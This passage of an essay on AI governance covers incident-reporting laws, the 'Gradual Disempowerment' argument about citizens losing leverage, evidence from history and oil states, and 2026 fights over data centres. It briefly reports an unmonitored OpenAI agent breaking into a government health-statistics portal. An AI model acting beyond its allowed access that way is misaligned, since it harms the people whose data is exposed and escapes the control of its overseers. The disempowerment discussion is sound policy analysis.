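It is uncertain how much of this will become law. Albanese promised mandatory reporting, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is only that the government "consider" it. David Shoebridge, a Greens politician, complained that the government is only considering the toughest measures. According to Qubit, the AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines deter such rich companies and wants their executives to face criminal liability.

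Europe and California already have laws of this kind. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market. The Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, so it is unclear how the Act would apply to an internal agent that ended up on a government website.

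California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law mostly defines these as incidents involving death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so a break-in at a portal for health statistics probably would not qualify. Many of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

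All of these laws act on the developer. They can make a company look for harm, admit to it and pay for it, much as workers' compensation made factory owners pay for deaths. Whether this changes what an AI system does depends on how much control the company has over the system. The Medicare case does not show that OpenAI lacked that control. Nobody was watching the agent closely enough to stop it, and there is no report that it resisted being stopped, so better monitoring might have been enough to prevent the harm.

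If a developer could not reliably correct its AI system, a fine would not make the system controllable, but the prospect of a large enough fine could persuade the company not to run it. If the fine were too small, the company might keep running the system and pay for the harm, as coal owners did under workers' compensation, unless a regulator could forbid the company to run it.

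## Whether people keep their political voice if AI does the work

Fines and regulators help only if a government is willing to use them against a powerful company. Governments have often done so because people could punish them if they didn't. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could deprive people of that power even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company might then have no reason to correct a harmful system, even if it easily could, because the people harmed could no longer put pressure on the company or the government.

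### How people could lose their leverage

The argument also covers culture, but the part that concerns political voice runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and states have served ordinary people fairly well, partly because they depended on people's labour, taxes and military service.
2. AI systems may come to do most of the work, and so provide most of the tax revenue and much of the policing and fighting.
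3. Firms and governments that do not depend on people have less reason to serve them.
4. Therefore, as AI takes over the work, economies and states will probably serve people less well.

People influence firms and governments deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a shop, and unintentionally when they work and spend. A woman can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because her own job gives her money to spend. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending is about 70% of it, so the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this unintended influence may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

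Public schools are an example. Suppose a government that cares only about revenue can spend $100,000 on a child's education. If that adds $150,000 to the taxes she pays over her lifetime, the government gains $50,000. If AI does most of the skilled work and her education adds only $20,000, the government loses $80,000 and will pay for her schooling only if somebody forces it to.

AI could weaken people's deliberate influence too. Miners who strike have no leverage if machines can dig the coal. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives, but automated forces might not refuse. Better surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it starts. Officials like those in the Chinese pollution experiment would then have less reason to answer a public complaint.

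People could lose their political voice without a coup. Firms that keep people in charge may lose business to firms that don't, states that rely on human officials may fall behind their rivals, and AI companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, and even what the existing laws meant.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people keep their wealth but lose their influence, and a harsher one, in which people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them. The milder outcome would be hard to recognise because GDP and living standards could both be rising, as they have for most of the past two centuries.

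David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, made the historical claim more bluntly on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. He said Western states have treated their people well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them. Countries that educated their people and gave them political power got better armies and more productive economies. On this view, competition between countries has favoured democracy but would stop doing so once machines could work and fight better than people.

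### Why elites gave people the vote

Social scientists disagree about whether rulers shared power because they needed people. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Elites could promise the poor more generous relief, but the poor had no reason to believe the payments would last once the danger had passed. The vote made the promise credible because it let the poor defend what they had won.

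Elites could also use force. Suppose a revolution would cost them everything they own, repression would cost them half, and the taxes that poor voters would impose would cost them 30%. They would extend the vote because it costs them least. If automated police reduced the cost of repression to 10%, they would use repression instead.

According to this theory, people gain the vote because they can threaten revolution, whether or not their work is needed. If machines did all the work, people could still make that threat as long as humans ran the police and the army. AI in the security forces would then be a greater danger to democracy than AI in offices and factories.

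Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found some evidence for the theory in a 2014 study of European countries between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how frightened an elite would have been, and found that these revolutions made elites more likely to widen the franchise. They also found some evidence that wars led to wider voting rights, which fits the view that states reward people they need as soldiers.

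Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who traced responsive government to rulers' need for taxes and troops. They also cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan to support their claim that states provided schools because they depended on their citizens. But Paglayan's 2022 study found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach children obedience. That motive is closer to fear of revolt than to a need for skilled workers. And if Lizzeri and Persico are right that elites widened the vote to get better public services, then elites did not always act out of fear.

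The history of the American South shows that people whose work is needed can still be treated badly and denied political power. Planters depended on enslaved workers but underfed those workers' children. Southern farms still needed Black workers after emancipation, but heavily Black counties gained extra state money only after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Machines took over most cotton picking in the same decade, so Black Southerners gained political power just as planters needed them less. Being needed can even hurt workers, because an employer who depends on cheap labour has a reason to keep them from leaving or voting.

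Premise 1 is therefore too simple as a general explanation. Dependence gives people leverage if they are free to withhold what the ruler needs, and some people have gained power for other reasons. But the premise is qualified by "partly", and strikes and taxes have mattered enough that losing both as sources of leverage would be serious.

### What oil did to governments

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them to show what could happen if government revenue came from AI. A ruler who sells oil needs few taxpayers and can use the proceeds to keep the army and the leading families loyal.

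In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that exported more oil were more authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere. He found some support for three explanations: oil money let governments tax less and spend more, it paid for stronger security forces, and it made countries rich without moving people into the kinds of jobs where they tend to demand a say.

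Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil countries may differ from others in ways that would have made them autocratic anyway. So they compared each country with its own past, over much longer periods than Ross had used. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic.

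Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long records combine two different periods. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then many governments nationalised the industry, and from about 1980 oil does seem to have hindered democracy. If this is right, oil's effect on democracy depends on who receives the money, and the political effect of AI may likewise depend on whether its profits go to governments, companies or households.

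Norway found its first large oil field in 1969 and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. The state takes a large share of the profits and saves much of the money in a public fund. But Norwegians had universal suffrage more than fifty years before the discovery, and they still work and pay income tax. Norway is good evidence that an established democracy can manage an enormous income from something other than work, but it doesn't show that a government would remain democratic if it no longer needed workers.

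Evidence from the Gulf monarchies doesn't clearly support either side. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work. The economy depends on them, but they cannot vote and would find it hard to strike, and many have worked in dangerous conditions. Citizens also have little political voice, and the economy needs their labour much less, yet they get generous public services and well-paid government jobs. This suggests that rulers can be generous to people whose work they don't need, at least while they can afford it and it keeps those people loyal.

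Evidence from oil states could understate the danger from AI. A ruler with oil still depends on the soldiers and officials he pays, but sufficiently capable AI might replace them.

Places such as Loudoun County in Virginia may offer a closer comparison. The county gets a large part of its tax revenue from data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, which employ few people for the revenue they bring in. If officials there began to neglect residents more than officials in similar counties did, that would be better evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument than oil provides.

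### Votes, pensions and property

People can vote without having a job. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies hesitate to cut their pensions, because older people vote in large numbers. Brazil's voting machines likewise led to more spending on health care without making poor people's work more valuable.

Pensioners have allies whom people without work might lack. Most workers help to pay for pensions through their taxes, and they have a reason to support them because they expect to retire. If AI did all the work, there would be no wages to tax. But nearly everyone would then be in the same position, and a majority that large should win any fair election. Voting would therefore fail to protect them only if elections stopped being fair or winning them stopped mattering. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections may still be held but lose their influence.

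People could also live on income from property, the researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he describes as very rough. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

This might keep humanity rich, but Davidson accepts that economic power would become much more concentrated. In a hypothetical economy, total income is $100 billion, with $60 billion from wages and $40 billion from capital. The richest tenth get 30% of the wages and 80% of the capital income, or $50 billion in all, and everyone else gets the other $50 billion. AI then triples total income, and wages disappear.

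| Income, in billions of dollars | Richest tenth | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 50 |
| After AI, no tax | 240 | 60 |
| After AI, 25% tax shared equally | 187.5 | 112.5 |

Without the tax, nine-tenths of the population are slightly better off than before, but their share of total income has fallen from half to a fifth. The tax would nearly double their income. Whether it is adopted depends on how much influence they still have over the government.

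Kulveit and colleagues also recommend taxing AI revenue, but they warn that people living on state payments would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. The government could then threaten to stop paying those who opposed it. Owning shares would give people more independence, but only while courts enforced their ownership, and governments have seized property before.

### AI on the citizen's side

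Davidson agrees that states may lose their reason to serve citizens whose work they don't need. He doubts that presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power too if AI is aligned, meaning it reliably does what people want. Truthful AI advisers could warn the few dozen people who control the leading countries and companies of the danger, and a group that small could reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

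That guess matters a great deal for whether anyone remains in control, but less for whether people keep their political voice. A village downstream of a mill does not benefit merely because the owner still controls it.

In a more hopeful passage of his notes, Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI system that represents their political interests. Such a system could read a long bill, notice a clause that would harm the user's town, and help her organise her neighbours. This could make it much easier to complain. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates as a remedy, along with faster democratic processes and required human oversight of critical decisions.

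AI delegates could make it easier for people to complain, but that would not give officials a reason to act on the complaints, and a user might want to complain about the company that supplied the delegate. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary fixes, because companies and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage. They say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people's gradual loss of influence.

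Davidson replies that a gradual loss of influence, unlike a sudden coup, leaves people time to understand the problem and respond. This is reasonable, but people would have to respond while they still had leverage, and many might see no reason to if living standards kept rising.

Nearly all of these replies assume that existing institutions keep working. Voting requires elections that a government can lose, property requires courts, and redistribution requires a government that will tax the powerful. An AI delegate helps only if officials have to listen to the person it represents. The threat of revolt does not depend on these institutions, but AI-run security forces could weaken it.

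### The fight over data centres

For now, AI companies need things that voters can refuse them. Data centres take up land and use large amounts of electricity and often water, and people nearby worry about power bills, shortages and noise. Few of these people work in data centres, so their leverage comes from votes and permits rather than labour.

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres across ten states, and backed restrictions in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), which also quotes a campaign group's claim that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

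Not all of these votes will stop a data centre from being built. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says that the measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes, and that trackers disagreed about how many there were. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. But in an earlier Wisconsin poll, voters who strongly opposed data centres ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

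In Texas, data centres became an issue in the race for governor. The Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promoted the state to the industry, but on 3 August, three months before his re-election vote, he stopped new data centres from connecting to the main Texas grid until regulators had audited them. TPR's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that about 90% of the requests came from data centres.

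The pause did not cover projects with their own power supply or places outside the main grid, such as El Paso (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres until the audit was complete. But two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after his order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). The agency said it then suspended the permits and shut down its automated filing system.

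Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to stop all new approvals until the legislature passed protective laws. He lost despite the support of Elon Musk, one of the industry's richest owners (The Korea Times, *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens*, 2026).

Later in November the environmental agency began processing permits again. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, Abbott's office had told the agency that grid officials had finished collecting information about effects on communities, although nobody had yet published the findings. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* cites a report that Musk's SpaceX has since received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre.

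The timing suggests that Abbott cared less about voters' objections once he had lost. But he had tied the halt to the audit from the beginning, so the halt might have ended then even if he had won.

The audit itself is better evidence of how leverage works. Texas regulators had earlier asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied. Abbott then ordered regulators to refuse a grid connection to any project that withheld the required information, and 95% of the projects in the audit responded. The grid operator, ERCOT, next asked developers for permission to publish each project's answers. Developers could refuse, and by 3 December only six of more than 400 projects had said they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The state will not name those that refuse. Texans may therefore find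 it hard to learn how much water a particular data centre uses, much as Australians could not have known about the Medicare breach until OpenAI told them.

Hinojosa takes office on 19 January. She wants rules on electricity, water, tax breaks and residents' part in decisions, but how long her freeze on new data centres lasts will depend on the legislature and her legal powers, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026). *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that she also wants developers to stop using non-disclosure agreements and to hire union labour. Union members could then refuse to work when a company needed a building finished, though they would have less leverage once it was complete.

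These voters still had jobs and paid taxes, so their success is weak evidence of what votes would achieve if the government no longer needed their work or taxes. They also mostly have power over where companies build. A town that bans a data centre protects its own water, but an AI system that runs in another state can still harm the town's residents. Some analysts expect projects to move elsewhere. If many states refused at once, companies would have fewer places to go, and voters could demand more than lower power bills in return for a permit, such as prompt reports when an AI system breaks into something.
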